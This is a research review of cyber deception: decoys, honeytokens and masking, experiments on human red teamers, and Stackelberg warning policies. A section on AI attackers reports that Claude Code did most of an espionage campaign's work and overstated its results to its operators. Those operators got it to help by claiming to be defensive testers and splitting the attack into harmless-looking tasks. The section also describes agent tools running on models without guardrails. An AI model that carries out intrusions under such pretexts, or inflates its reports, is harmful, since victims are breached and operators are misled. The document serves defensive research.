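# Modelling how attackers think to design cyber deception and AI defenders

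## Background: decoys, attackers and models of their decisions

Cyber deception means planting false information in a computer network to mislead whoever breaks into it. The planted items are called decoys, and may be a server that no employee uses, a password that opens nothing, or a false warning. The survey *Cyber Deception for Computer and Network Security* (Lu, Wang and Zhao, 2020) uses a definition in which the defender takes planned actions to mislead or confuse attackers, who then act, or hold back from acting, in a way that helps the defence. Getting attackers to respond this way is the hard part, because even a technically perfect fake server achieves nothing if intruders have no reason to pick it. Some researchers therefore start by modelling how intruders decide, then choose decoys to suit the model.

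### The course of an intrusion

An intruder who wants the payroll database of a mid-sized company first scans the network, sending probes to a range of addresses. The replies show which addresses have machines, what services those machines run and often which version of the software. The intruder then takes control of a machine that looks weak, through an unpatched flaw or a stolen password. This foothold is seldom the payroll server itself, so the intruder has to spread, which security professionals call lateral movement. The intruder searches the first machine for passwords and configuration files, uses them to try to get into neighbouring machines and scans again from the new position. Finally, the intruder may copy the records out (exfiltration), encrypt them for ransom or shut something down, depending on the goal.

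Lu and colleagues describe network attacks in much this order. They observe that traditional defences mostly react after the attack and offer little against its early stages. In those stages the intruder also knows least about the network, and so has the most use for any information, true or false.

### Kinds of decoy and where they act

A honeypot is a fake machine or service with no legitimate use, so any contact with it is suspect. In the payroll example, a honeypot might be a server called "payroll-backup" that nobody needs for their job.

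A honeytoken, or canary, is a fake credential, file or record that raises an alert when someone reads or uses it. Similarly, some bank tellers keep a bundle of notes in the till that sets off a silent alarm when a robber lifts it out.

Masking works on real machines. The defender makes a machine look to a scan like a different kind of machine, so that the payroll server, say, answers like a printer. A jeweller who moves stock in a plumber's van has the same idea. (The vocabulary is not settled. Lu and colleagues call this "repackaging" and keep "masking" for hiding or erasing information outright.)

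A deceptive signal is a message to the attacker that is sometimes false, such as a warning that a machine is monitored. A "Beware of the dog" sign keeps burglars out of houses without dogs only because some houses with the sign do have one. The defender therefore has to calculate how often the signal can be false before attackers start to ignore it.

During the scan, the defender can fill unused addresses with fake machines. A network tarpit does this with a single program that answers as though it were many hosts. Lu and colleagues note that researchers have built a detector called Degreaser, which recognises tarpits from the packets they send. An attacker could run it too. At the foothold stage, a honeypot can display the flaw that an intruder hopes to find. A honey-patch is a subtler version, in which the defender repairs the flaw on the real server but redirects attempts to exploit it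 to an unpatched copy, where they appear to succeed.

Honeytokens work during the spread, when the intruder searches a captured laptop, finds what looks like an administrator's password and tries it. Honeywords apply the same principle to the password file. The file holds several passwords for each account, only one of them genuine, and a thief who cracks it cannot tell which. A login with one of the fake passwords reveals the theft. Deception is also possible at the goal, where a thief can leave with fake records.

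### Detect, delay, divert, deter

Deception can have four effects, and a decoy that is good for one may be useless for another.

Detection requires the least from the attacker, since touching a decoy once is enough. Legitimate users have no reason to use a honeypot, so an alert from one is stronger evidence of an attack than an alert from a system that must separate hostile from ordinary traffic, though a lost employee or a routine inventory scan occasionally causes a false alarm. Delay is the time an intruder spends on fakes. It helps only if the defender uses that time to respond, or if the intruder runs out of patience or money. Diversion sends the attack to the wrong target. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) describes a strict form of diversion. A router watches each visitor to a web application and, once a visitor has touched a decoy or otherwise shown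 hostile intent, sends every later request from that visitor to an isolated copy of the application. Deterrence means that the intruder gives up or never starts.

These effects can conflict, because diversion requires an attacker who mistakes the decoy for the real thing, while deterrence requires one who fears decoys. The defender may create that fear deliberately through disclosure, which means telling the attacker that decoys may be present without saying where. Lu and colleagues classify the outcomes of a deception as believed, suspected or disbelieved, and count disbelief as total failure. That is right for a honeypot meant to hold an intruder's attention, but too harsh for a network whose owner would be content for the intruder to decide that half the machines are traps and go elsewhere. Evaluating a deception system therefore has to start with which effect it was meant to have, because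 different effects need different measures (alerts raised, hours lost, attacks on decoys, attacks abandoned).

### Why the attacker's mind matters

Unlike a firewall, which drops a forbidden packet whatever its sender is thinking, a decoy works only if someone decides to act on it, by attacking a machine, trusting a password or heeding a warning.

How an intruder chooses machines can greatly change the chance that they hit a honeypot. Suppose a network has ten machines, three of them honeypots, and an intruder picks three different machines at random. The chance of touching at least one honeypot is 1 − (7/10 × 6/9 × 5/8), or about 71%. But intruders do not pick at random. If they go for whatever looks oldest and the honeypots look oldest, their first attempt hits one. If they avoid anything that looks too easy, they may never touch those same honeypots.

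People choose with limited memory, attention and information, and so depart from the optimal choice in regular ways, a condition known as bounded rationality. They may give too much weight to what happened last, or stay on a fruitless path because they have already spent hours on it. A defender can predict these errors and plan for them because they are regular rather than random. Lu and colleagues contrast deception with moving target defence, in which the defender keeps changing addresses and configurations so that whatever the attacker has learned goes out of date. Moving target defence makes work for any attacker, while deception relies on knowing a particular opponent's weaknesses. They acknowledge that a model of one person's state of mind is hard to generalise to the next.

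A cognitive model is a program that simulates how people perceive, remember and choose in order to predict their decisions. It uses what an attacker has seen and the results of their earlier moves to estimate the probability of each move they could make next. An instance-based learning model, for example, calculates the value of each option from the remembered outcomes of similar past choices.

MITRE ATT&CK is a standard framework that lists the tactics and techniques intruders use, such as reusing stolen passwords. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) describes joint work with MITRE to add techniques that involve language models. The framework does not model how attackers make decisions, so a defender cannot use it to predict which of two passwords an intruder will try first, or whether someone who has just been caught by a honeypot will avoid the next machine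 that resembles it. A cognitive model has to predict both, and observers can then check its predictions against what people do. ATT&CK is still useful for building such a model because it supplies the moves among which the modelled attacker chooses.

### AI attackers in real intrusions

Researchers developed most of these ideas with human intruders in mind. *Using Psychology to ReSCIND Cyberattacks* (2023) introduced a programme from IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, to exploit attackers' decision biases. It rests on the premise that the most sophisticated and persistent attacks are primarily human-driven, which was in doubt two and a half years later.

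Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025. A group that Anthropic named GTG-1002 and identified as Chinese and state-sponsored had used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to attack roughly 30 organisations, including technology firms, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The operators had told Claude that they worked for security firms and were running defensive tests, and their software split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless.

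Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, at peak rates of several operations a second. People chose the targets and stepped in at a few points to decide whether to move from scanning to exploitation, whether to use the stolen credentials and what data to take. In one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. Of the attack's familiar stages, the spread through internal services is the most interesting for a designer of decoys, because Claude, once authorised, gathered credentials and tried them systematically on those services, which is the behaviour honeytokens are designed to catch.

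Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes reported credentials that did not work, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Bug reports suggest that this problem is fading, according to Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Invented flaws were a serious problem for bug-bounty programmes in 2025, but in 2026 the software project curl was receiving more reports of confirmed vulnerabilities than before AI.

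GTG-1002 had to build its own attack framework, but a year later anyone could download ARTEX, an open-source tool for penetration testing, the authorised attacking of a system to find its weaknesses. A developer using the name Autumn-27 released it in July 2026. The user states a goal in ordinary language, and a team of AI agents turns it into commands. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), ARTEX relies on outside AI models, and the copies under attackers' control ran mostly on DeepSeek's Flash models, which are cheap and showed no observable guardrails when the user described the work as penetration testing. Roh and colleagues recount that criminals and spies were using ARTEX by late August.

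The best-known case is the compromise of ConnectWise, a maker of IT management software. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes it to a group it calls Storm-0940. *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (Kapko, 2026) quotes Microsoft figures showing that the attackers reached more than 2,250 tenants (separate customer environments in Microsoft's cloud) at 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute. *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026) adds, also from Microsoft's account, that the group went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours in several instances, and that most of its targeting failed.

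Other intruders began using the same tool. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) documents data theft from financial institutions. According to the FBI, that campaign exposed about 67,000 people. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes spying on several high-value targets.

The developer withdrew ARTEX on 8 October, to little effect. In early November, Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) reported 1,608 live, publicly reachable installations. By December, researchers had found 8,427 exposed consoles, 7,596 of which first appeared after the withdrawal, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026). Legitimate testers may run some of these consoles, but Check Point also saw inside consoles run by attackers, who set an objective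 and left the agents to pursue it, often with very little human involvement.

An AI attacker is a language model with tools that carries out an intrusion with little or no human direction. A worm, an older kind of automated attack, runs the same script on every machine it infects, as Mittelsteadt and colleagues point out, while an AI agent adapts at each step. Because the agent makes choices, defenders can try to influence it with decoys. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (5 December 2026) lists fast decisions, rapid changes to failed requests and the use of newly discovered credentials as common signs of such attackers. "Super intelligence" is the bureau's term for the AI involved.

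It is much less clear whether these choices resemble a person's. In *China State-Aligned Group Storm-0940 Used Agentic AI*, Burke (2026) quotes Microsoft as saying that agents are "not constrained by factors affecting humans": they work through nights and holidays and try several routes at once. A decoy that works by wearing people out may have no effect on agents. Their speed also changes how useful each effect of a decoy is. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* that ARTEX is noisy and sets off defenders' sensors, but moves too fast for defenders to keep up easily. An alert that a person reads the next morning is little use against a three-hour intrusion, which strengthens the case for decoys that delay or divert attackers without waiting for a person to respond.

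### The order of work

Building a defence on a model of the attacker takes eight steps, and most of them need the product of an earlier one.

1. Observe human attackers, with decoys and without, in a setting that records every scan, attack and retreat.
2. Compute a baseline, the best deception against a perfectly rational attacker. The usual tool is a Stackelberg security game, in which the defender commits to a policy first and the attacker responds to it. Without this baseline nobody can tell whether the psychology added anything.
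3. Model the people observed, and check the model's predictions against choices that it was not fitted to.
4. Adapt the deception to the individual intruder, by updating the model during the attack and by detecting or provoking particular biases.
5. Train an AI defender, a program that chooses defensive actions itself, against the modelled attacker. The model can play far more rounds than human volunteers could, but if it is wrong, the defender learns to beat an opponent who does not exist.
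6. Repeat the human tests with AI attackers, and redesign the decoys where the results differ.
7. Test against informed attackers, who know or suspect that decoys are present.
8. Deploy the decoys in a working network, where ordinary employees can stumble on them too, and measure whether they have the effect their designer intended.

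## Observing human attackers: test settings and the effect of decoys

Modelling how attackers make decisions requires records of people making them, and real break-ins seldom provide good ones. Major, Souza and colleagues (2021) point out in *Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data* that defenders often notice a skilled intruder late and can only guess at the intruder's goals from the traces. Researchers therefore stage their own attacks, and what they learn depends heavily on the setting and on who plays the attacker.

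### Five settings

The simplest setting is an abstract online game, such as the Insider Attack Game, in which players choose computers to attack for points. A judgement task is closer to real work. In *Honeyquest* (Kahlhofer, Achleitner and colleagues, 2024), people look at snapshots of a system, such as a list of files, and mark what they would attack.

Participants in a simulated network can scan and attack machines, but the machines and possible moves are simplified. *An Exploratory Study of a Masking Strategy of Cyberdeception* used a simulator called CyberVAN and found that people tended to prefer the safer option. *Decoys in Cybersecurity* (2021) tested two-sided deception, in which fake machines look real and real machines look fake.

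A cyber range is a realistic copy of an organisation's network, built for attack and defence exercises. Capture-the-flag contests, in which players race to find hidden files or codes called flags, can use the same equipment. The flags make scoring easy, but players already know what is worth finding, whereas a real intruder has to work it out. *The World (of CTF) is Not Enough Data* argues that such contests are not enough to measure how attackers think.

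Only a live honeypot on the open internet attracts real attackers. Kahlhofer and colleagues recount a 2011 experiment in which Nikiforakis and others put six tempting files on public file-hosting services and logged downloads from 80 internet addresses in a month. The researchers could not ask the downloaders what they wanted. Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026) note in *Rouxii* that simple honeypots capture mostly automated activity rather than people.

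| Setting | Realism | Sample and cost | Knowledge of intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract online game | Low | Large and cheap | High, since the researcher sets the rewards |
| Judgement on snapshots | Real-looking text, but no consequences | Dozens of people, under an hour each | Each mark shows an intention, but not the reason |
| Simulated network | Moderate | Moderate | High, since the researcher sets the task |
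| Cyber range | High | Expensive, a day or more per person | Good, from instructions, recordings and reports |
| Live honeypot | Highest | Cheap per visitor, but slow and uncontrolled | Almost none |

### Crowd workers, students or professionals

Researchers can easily recruit large numbers of crowd workers from sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. These workers can show, for instance, whether people in general overreact to a recent loss, but most have never broken into a computer. Computing students know the tools better, but Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues (2019) argue in *The Tularosa Study* that students still lack the experience and mindset of sophisticated attackers, and that results from anonymous internet volunteers generalise no better.

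Researchers usually study red teamers in place of criminals. These are security professionals hired to test a system by attacking it. They use the right tools, but they are expensive, and nobody has documented well how their behaviour differs from that of criminals. Their skill also varies widely. Participants in the Tularosa study had on average nearly eight years of experience in security but only about four in breaking into networks, a skill at which they rated themselves 2.9 out of 5.

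### Tularosa: decoys and a warning

In the Tularosa study, 139 professional red teamers each attacked a private copy of the same company network on a cyber range. The network had 25 Windows machines, 25 Linux machines and 130 user accounts. For about half of the participants, the researchers added 50 fake machines, which were simple honeypots. These answered scans almost exactly as the real machines did, but every login or exploit against them failed.

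The second variable was disclosure. Some participants' instructions included the extra line "There may be deception on the network." Some participants with decoys and some without received this warning, which made four groups. The instructions asked everyone to imagine belonging to an advanced hacking group with a foothold in the company. They had a day to gather as much useful information as they could without endangering later operations, and there were no flags to find.

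Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, analysed 123 of the participants, after excluding sessions that had faulty data or started late. The data consisted of keystrokes, screen recordings, network traffic, decoy alerts and the participants' own reports. Several measures concern EternalBlue, a well-known Windows exploit that worked on some of the real machines.

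| Measure | No decoys, no warning | Warning only | Decoys only | Decoys and warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 35 | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| EternalBlue alerts on real machines, mean | 3.87 | 3.82 | 2.90 | 0.87 |
| Successful exploits reported, mean | 8.4 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| EternalBlue success messages, total | 235 | 95 | 93 | 107 |
| EternalBlue failure messages, total | 1,121 | 1,092 | 3,015 | 1,098 |
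| Participants seen taking valuable files | 9 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Decoys hindered the attackers. People who faced them reported fewer successful exploits (p = 0.011; chance alone would produce so large a gap about once in 90 experiments). They also aimed commands at fewer real machines, about 23 on average compared with 32 for people without decoys. Thirteen people without decoys took valuable files, compared with six who faced them, a difference just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.055).

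In the networks with decoys, 52% of the commands that named a machine's address targeted a decoy. Half of the machines were decoys, so attackers choosing at random would have targeted them about as often. The decoys worked by spreading the attackers' effort over more machines, and did not need to be more attractive than the real ones.

Every participant who faced decoys also set off a decoy alert before reporting a successful exploit on a real machine. This is the most useful result for a defender who wants to detect intruders, but it depends on how many decoys there were. An intruder who contacts five of 100 machines at random, when 50 are fake, has a 97% chance of hitting at least one decoy. With two decoys among 50 real machines, the chance is 18%.

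The overall pattern in the published statistics is more trustworthy than any single number. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues ran every planned comparison between groups but, for lack of space, reported only the significant ones, so readers cannot tell how many comparisons they made. The paper also contains small errors, such as giving p = 0.0034 for the finding that fewer people tried to use a stolen administrator account in the group with decoys and a warning than in the control group. The test statistic printed beside it corresponds to about 0.034.

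### Why the warning needed decoys behind it

Among people facing decoys, those who had read the warning touched their first decoy sooner, after an average of 12 minutes compared with 21 for the others. On average, they also aimed the attack tool Metasploit at more decoys (3.4 compared with 1.7). But only 11 of them tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 of those without a warning.

The failure messages in the table help explain this. People who did not know about the deception ran the same exploit repeatedly, often blaming themselves or their tools, while those who knew had another explanation for a failure and moved on. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues interpret the drop in logins as lost progress. It could equally mean that warned people were better at leaving a fake machine alone, in which case the warning brought earlier detection but reduced the delay that a decoy can cause.

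The warned group still made the least progress on several measures, although only one participant correctly identified any decoys. People who know there are decoys but can't tell which machines are fake can come to doubt all of them. The participant who found some decoys also dismissed several real machines as fake, and wrote, "Every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot." This participant also thought that looking for the deception had wasted a lot of time. Warned participants, with and without decoys, took an average of 175 minutes to aim Metasploit at their first real machine, compared with 129 for unwarned participants, though this difference may also be due to chance (p = 0.072).

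In the Tularosa study, Ferguson-Walter and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of the warning alone when they compared the two groups without decoys. Cordeiro and colleagues nevertheless summarise the study as showing that attackers who merely heard that deception might be present made less progress. Some figures suggest such an effect, such as the 4.8 successful exploits against 8.4, but others, such as the EternalBlue alerts, show no difference. With about 30 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

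Warning people about deception gives them something to blame when an attack fails for no obvious reason. Fake machines cause such failures constantly, but a freshly built simulation without decoys causes few, which may explain why a warning alone would do little on this network. One warned participant on a decoy-free network did, however, complain of spending a day going down rabbit holes. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think the odd settings and careless users of a real network would cause more of these failures, and they cite earlier pilot studies on a working network in support.

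The wording of the warning may also matter. In the pilots, the researchers told participants specifically to expect decoys, and the participants started more slowly. The vaguer Tularosa warning seems to have led participants to look for the deception.

On the second day, the researchers gave no warnings, removed the decoys from the groups that had faced them, and gave decoys to the control group. The dissertation *Exploratory Data Analysis of Defensive Cyber Deception Experimentation* reanalysed more than 200 gigabytes of the study's network traffic. It supports the finding that decoys work better when attackers know about them, and suggests that the effect lasts.

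### Moonraker: false answers from individual machines

A defender can also leave the network mostly as it is and make individual machines return false information. *The Moonraker Study* (Shade, Rogers and colleagues, 2020) tested this with Moonraker, software that intercepts commands and alters their effects or output. The 59 participants worked for a technology company and had passed a test of basic technical skill. They believed they were evaluating a training video on red teaming, followed by a practical exercise. The exercise was to steal a file in six steps, and Moonraker interfered with the first five for half of the participants.

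1. The participant listed the machines on the network. Two of the four possible targets on the list were fake.
2. The participant connected to a target. Connections to a fake machine failed, but the screen reported success.
3. The participant copied a program to the target. On a fake machine this produced an ordinary Windows error. On a real one, Moonraker substituted a different program under the same name on the first attempt.
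4. The participant scheduled the program to run. Moonraker set it to start five minutes late.
5. The participant copied the program's output back. Moonraker corrupted the file, which a repeated attempt could put right.
6. The participant sent the file to an outside server, without interference.

Significantly more people completed the theft without the deception than with it. Those who succeeded despite it took significantly longer, and the deceived group reported more confusion and surprise. None of them knew about the deception, so the experiment did not measure the effect of disclosing it.

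Shade and colleagues also found that a smaller proportion of commands succeeded in the deceived group. This is weaker evidence than task completion and time taken, because commands that Moonraker had sabotaged counted as failures. Even the better measures come from a closed setting in which the researchers had disabled two standard Windows commands and forbidden PowerShell, a more powerful tool, because Moonraker could not falsify their results. A real intruder would be free to try them.

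### Honeyquest: what people mark as bait

Building a range takes months, which is too slow for comparing 25 decoy ideas. Honeyquest instead shows participants a few lines of text like those an intruder would meet, such as a file listing or the headers that a web server sends with a page. Participants can put an exploit mark on any line worth attacking, put a trap mark on any line to avoid, or leave the text unmarked. An exploit mark on a decoy line counts as taking the bait.

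Kahlhofer and colleagues prepared 174 snapshots. Of these, 80 were harmless, 23 contained a real weakness and 71 contained a decoy. The 47 participants (35 security professionals and 12 hacking contest players) gave 3,669 answers, taking a median of 19 seconds for each. They fell for the decoy in 37% of their answers to snapshots with decoys and recognised it as a trap in 15%. They found the real weakness in 44% of the snapshots that had one.

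They also marked something as exploitable in 44% of the harmless snapshots. This is not directly comparable with the 44% for risky snapshots, because any marked line counts in a harmless snapshot while only the right line counts in a risky one. Still, people in this task readily saw opportunities that were not there. They just as readily suspected traps where there were none. A web header containing a joke about penguins received 27 trap marks, as many as any decoy.

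Designers can learn from the results for individual decoys. People marked a file called "passwords.txt" for exploitation in 46% of answers, but as a trap in 49%. They marked "backup.tar.gz", a decoy that looks like an ordinary archive, for exploitation in 61%. Hardly anyone noticed a fake logging address. Among the harmless files, people marked ".bash_history", a record of past commands, for exploitation 151 times and never as a trap, which makes it a promising model for a honeytoken.

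The most cited result is that people spotted a real weakness 22% less often when a decoy was present. Kahlhofer and colleagues measured this by showing the same person a snapshot with a real weakness twice, once unchanged and once with a decoy added. Across 216 such pairs, people marked the weakness 87 times without the decoy and 68 times with it.

(87 − 68) / 87 ≈ 22%

The fall is relative; in absolute terms, the rate went from 40% to 31% of answers, so the decoy distracted people in roughly one case in eleven. The combined result is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0013), although the test treats the pairs as independent when many came from the same people. The comparison covered only five types of decoy. Two had a significant effect individually, and both were fake web headers that drew attention away from outdated server software.

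Judgements of this kind may still predict behaviour. Three of the filenames came from the 2011 file-hosting experiment, and Honeyquest's participants ranked them in the same order as the real downloaders did. This is encouraging, though three names would match by chance one time in six. The method is far cheaper than a range, so it suits narrowing down many decoys before testing the best ones in a setting where people can act.

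### How such studies go wrong

Volunteers expect an exercise. Red teamers in the Tularosa study read in their contract that they would take part in events measuring the effectiveness of defensive software, so even those who received no warning had some reason to be suspicious. Honeyquest told everyone that there would be traps. Some participants came to believe every snapshot was full of them and thought it better to mark too much than too little. Moonraker's cover story was the best protection against such expectations, but the researchers had to maintain it through ten sessions over seven months.

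The Tularosa study also had no human defenders or live intrusion detection, so participants faced no consequences for setting off a decoy. An intruder who risks losing a foothold might move more slowly or leave. Deterrence is particularly hard to observe in such a study because participants have agreed to attack one network for the day and have no other target. A better test would end the session or reduce the payment after an alert, and would let participants quit and keep what they had earned.

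Many convenient measures give higher scores to attackers who generate more noise. Warned participants in Tularosa set off about 19,700 decoy alerts each, compared with 12,100 for the others, but a decoy raises an alert whenever any packet arrives. Someone who carelessly scans the network twice can therefore look far more deceived than someone who spends three hours on one fake server. Keystroke counts have a similar fault, since a person who has stopped to think looks the same as one who is stuck. Better measures are the number of people who reached a real target or took real data, and how long they needed.

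But those outcomes are rare, and samples are small. For *A Case Study on the Use of Representativeness Bias as a Defense*, Hitaj, Denker and colleagues (2025) ran two-hour contests at two hacker conferences. One group had 30 people and another had only seven. Only one of the two challenges showed an effect, with participants spending about 21 extra seconds on pages that held no vulnerability.

Even Tularosa was small for its most important question, whether a defence reduces the share of attackers who take valuable files. In the control group, 26% of participants took them. An experiment would need roughly 140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 13%, which is more people than Tularosa had in its four groups combined.

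## Computing the best deception against a rational attacker

Experiments such as Tularosa can show that a network with decoys does better than one without, but not how close the decoys came to the best deception available. Game theory provides that benchmark by assuming that the attacker knows the odds and always takes the option with the highest average payoff, then calculating the defender's best deception against that attacker.

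### Stackelberg security games

In a Stackelberg security game, the defender has too few guards or analysts to protect every target, so it commits to a probability of protecting each one. The attacker learns these probabilities by watching, then picks a target without knowing where the guards are that day. Security agencies have used such games to plan port patrols and schedule air marshals.

Commitment matters because the defender may later be tempted to do something else. Suppose a bus company charges $3 for a ticket and fines fare dodgers $100. If inspectors check 4% of journeys, dodging costs $4 on average, so rational passengers buy a ticket. But once everyone pays, the company could save money by stopping the checks, and passengers who foresee this will stop paying. The threat of a fine works only if the company is committed to the checks. More generally, according to *Stackelberg vs.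 Nash in Security Games* (2014), a defender who commits first does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium, a situation in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

### The rules of the Insider Attack Game

The Insider Attack Game applies this to a company network. In *Towards a Cognitive Theory of Cyber Deception*, Cranford, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) describe the version they tested on people. The player acts as an employee who wants to steal data from six computers. Two security analysts, controlled by the software, each monitor one computer per turn. Beside each computer, the screen shows the reward for a successful attack, the penalty for being caught and the percentage of the time an analyst monitors that computer.

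1. The player selects a computer.
2. The game asks whether the player wants to access it. Sometimes a warning comes first: "This computer is being monitored!"
3. The player attacks or withdraws. An attack earns the reward if nobody is monitoring the computer and costs the penalty if an analyst is. Withdrawing scores zero.

After five practice turns, the player plays four rounds of 25 turns, with six new computers in each round. The software sets the monitoring probabilities so that, before any warning, all six computers offer about the same average gain. If one offered more, a rational attacker would always choose it, and the defender would do better to move some monitoring there.

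### Deriving the warning policy

The warnings follow a policy called peSSE, short for "Strong Stackelberg Equilibrium with Persuasion", which Xu, Rabinovich and colleagues published in 2015 in *Exploring Information Asymmetry in Two-Stage Security Games*. The policy exploits the one thing the attacker cannot learn by watching, which is whether an analyst is monitoring the chosen computer at that moment.

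Let x be the probability that an analyst is monitoring the computer, R the reward and L the loss if caught. Without warnings, an attack gains on average

(1 − x)R − xL

If this is negative, a rational attacker stays away and the defender needs no warning. If it is positive, the attacker always attacks.

Under peSSE, the defender always warns when an analyst is monitoring the computer. When nobody is, the defender warns with probability q. A true warning therefore appears with probability x and a false one with probability (1 − x)q. For an attacker who ignores warnings, attacks after a warning contribute

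(1 − x)qR − xL

to the average gain. The defender wants q to be as high as possible, because each false warning that the attacker believes saves an unmonitored computer. But once this expression rises above zero, ignoring warnings pays. The best q therefore makes it exactly zero:

q = xL / ((1 − x)R)

The attacker is then indifferent between attacking and withdrawing after a warning, and the theory assumes that an indifferent attacker withdraws.

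The true warnings make the false ones believable. Each true warning carries a possible loss of L for the attacker, which is enough to balance L/R false warnings, so a defender who gave no warning about a monitored computer would have to give fewer false ones.

For a computer with x = 0.4, R = 6 and L = 4, q = 1.6/3.6, or about 0.44. In 90 turns, an analyst monitors the computer in 36, and all of these produce a true warning. Of the other 54 turns, 24 produce a false warning and 30 produce none. Warnings appear in 60 of the 90 turns, or two thirds. If the computer never showed warnings, a rational attacker would attack every turn and succeed in 54 (60%). With warnings, the attacker attacks only in the 30 turns without one (33%) and always succeeds.

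The same formula gives very different policies for the six computers in the game's first round:

| Reward | Penalty | Monitoring probability | Average gain without warnings | Chance of a warning when unmonitored | Turns with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 22% | 1.3 | 14% | 33% |
| 8 | 5 | 51% | 1.4 | 65% | 83% |
| 9 | 9 | 42% | 1.4 | 72% | 84% |
| 9 | 10 | 40% | 1.4 | 74% | 84% |
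| 2 | 6 | 8% | 1.4 | 26% | 32% |
| 5 | 5 | 36% | 1.4 | 56% | 72% |

### Why the attacker's gain stays the same

In the 90-turn example, an attacker gains 180 points either by ignoring the warnings (54 × 6 − 36 × 4) or by obeying them (30 × 6). An attacker who obeys gives up 24 successful thefts, worth 144 points, but avoids 36 captures, which would have lost the same number. In general, an obedient attacker gains (1 − x)(1 − q)R, and substituting the formula for q turns this into (1 − x)R − xL, the gain from ignoring the warnings.

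Xu and colleagues prove that this holds for any optimal warning policy. Extra information cannot make a rational attacker worse off, because the attacker can always ignore it. The defender bluffs up to the point where the information is worth nothing to the attacker.

The defender still benefits, because attacker and defender value the outcomes differently. Say the defender gains C from catching an attacker and loses D from a successful theft. If the attacker ignored the warnings, the attacks that followed them would be worth an average of xC − (1 − x)qD = x(C − DL/R) to the defender. Deterring these attacks helps only if C is less than DL/R, which in the example means less than two thirds of D. If the defender's gains and losses exactly mirror the attacker's (a zero-sum game), C equals DL/R and warnings achieve nothing.

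An organisation that mainly wants to protect its data easily meets this condition, but one that wants to catch and study intruders may not, because under peSSE a rational attacker never attacks a monitored computer. The theory also covers the opposite case, in which the attacker would rather stay away and the defender wants to catch the attacker more than it fears a theft. The best signals then encourage an attack, and Xu and colleagues give a honeypot as an example of a suitable target.

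Xu and colleagues illustrate the possible benefit with air marshals. Their formula can be applied to a case with nine marshals and 20 equally important flights. An attacker gains 1 point on an unprotected flight and loses 1 on a protected one, while the defender loses 2 points if the attacked flight is unprotected and gains 1 if it is protected. Each flight has a marshal 45% of the time, so an attacker gains 0.1 points on average. That is enough to provoke an attack, and the defender loses 0.65 points on average. If the captain announces a marshal whenever one is aboard, and on 82% of the flights without one, a rational attacker proceeds only 10% of the time and the defender's average loss falls to 0.2.

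These results hold only if the defender sticks to the policy. Once an intruder has selected an unmonitored computer, a false warning does the defender no harm, so the defender is tempted to warn every time. An intruder who expects this learns nothing from a warning and attacks anyway. The intruder must also be unable to tell from other evidence whether anyone is monitoring the computer. The defender must know what the intruder stands to gain and lose, though Xu, Freeman and colleagues have extended the approach to players with private information about their payoffs.

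### Choosing how machines answer a scan

In *Deceiving Cyber Adversaries*, Schlenker, Thakoor and colleagues (2018) model masking, in which a defender chooses the configuration each machine appears to have when an attacker scans it. How much the attacker would gain from a machine depends on its true configuration, such as its operating system, web server and files. Some disguises are technically impossible, and the defender must pay for the others from a limited budget.

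The attacker cannot distinguish machines that look alike, so an attack on a group of identical-looking machines hits one at random, and the expected gain is the group's average value. An attacker who knows the defender's scheme attacks the group with the highest average, so the defender chooses the disguises that make this highest average as low as possible.

Schlenker and colleagues use an example with three machines, worth 10, 0 and 6 points to the attacker. The first can only look like a Linux machine and the third only like a Windows machine, while the second can look like either. If it looks like Linux, the averages are 5 for Linux and 6 for Windows, and the attacker gets 6. If it looks like Windows, the averages are 10 and 3, and the attacker gets 10. The defender should therefore disguise it as Linux. If all three could look the same, the attacker would get only 5.33, the average of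 the whole network. No set of disguises can do better, because at least one group always has an average at or above the network's.

The defender in this game does not randomise from day to day, because administrators seldom reconfigure a network. Finding the best disguises is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast for every large network, so Schlenker and colleagues also tried a shortcut. It takes the machines in random order and gives each the disguise that least raises the attacker's best average gain. It repeats this for 1,000 orders and keeps the best result. On simulated networks of 15 machines, the shortcut took less than a second, and the attacker gained only about 2 to 3% more than under the best disguises.

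The answer changes if the attacker is naive, meaning that they have a fixed preference for certain appearances. Suppose the attacker always goes for Windows. The defender should then make the worthless machine look like Windows, which cuts the attacker's gain from 6 to 3. But if the attacker knows the scheme, the same disguise exposes the machine worth 10. In simulations with up to 20 machines, planning for a naive attacker likewise did much better when the assumption was right, and usually much worse when the attacker knew the scheme. Schlenker and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers fall between these extremes.

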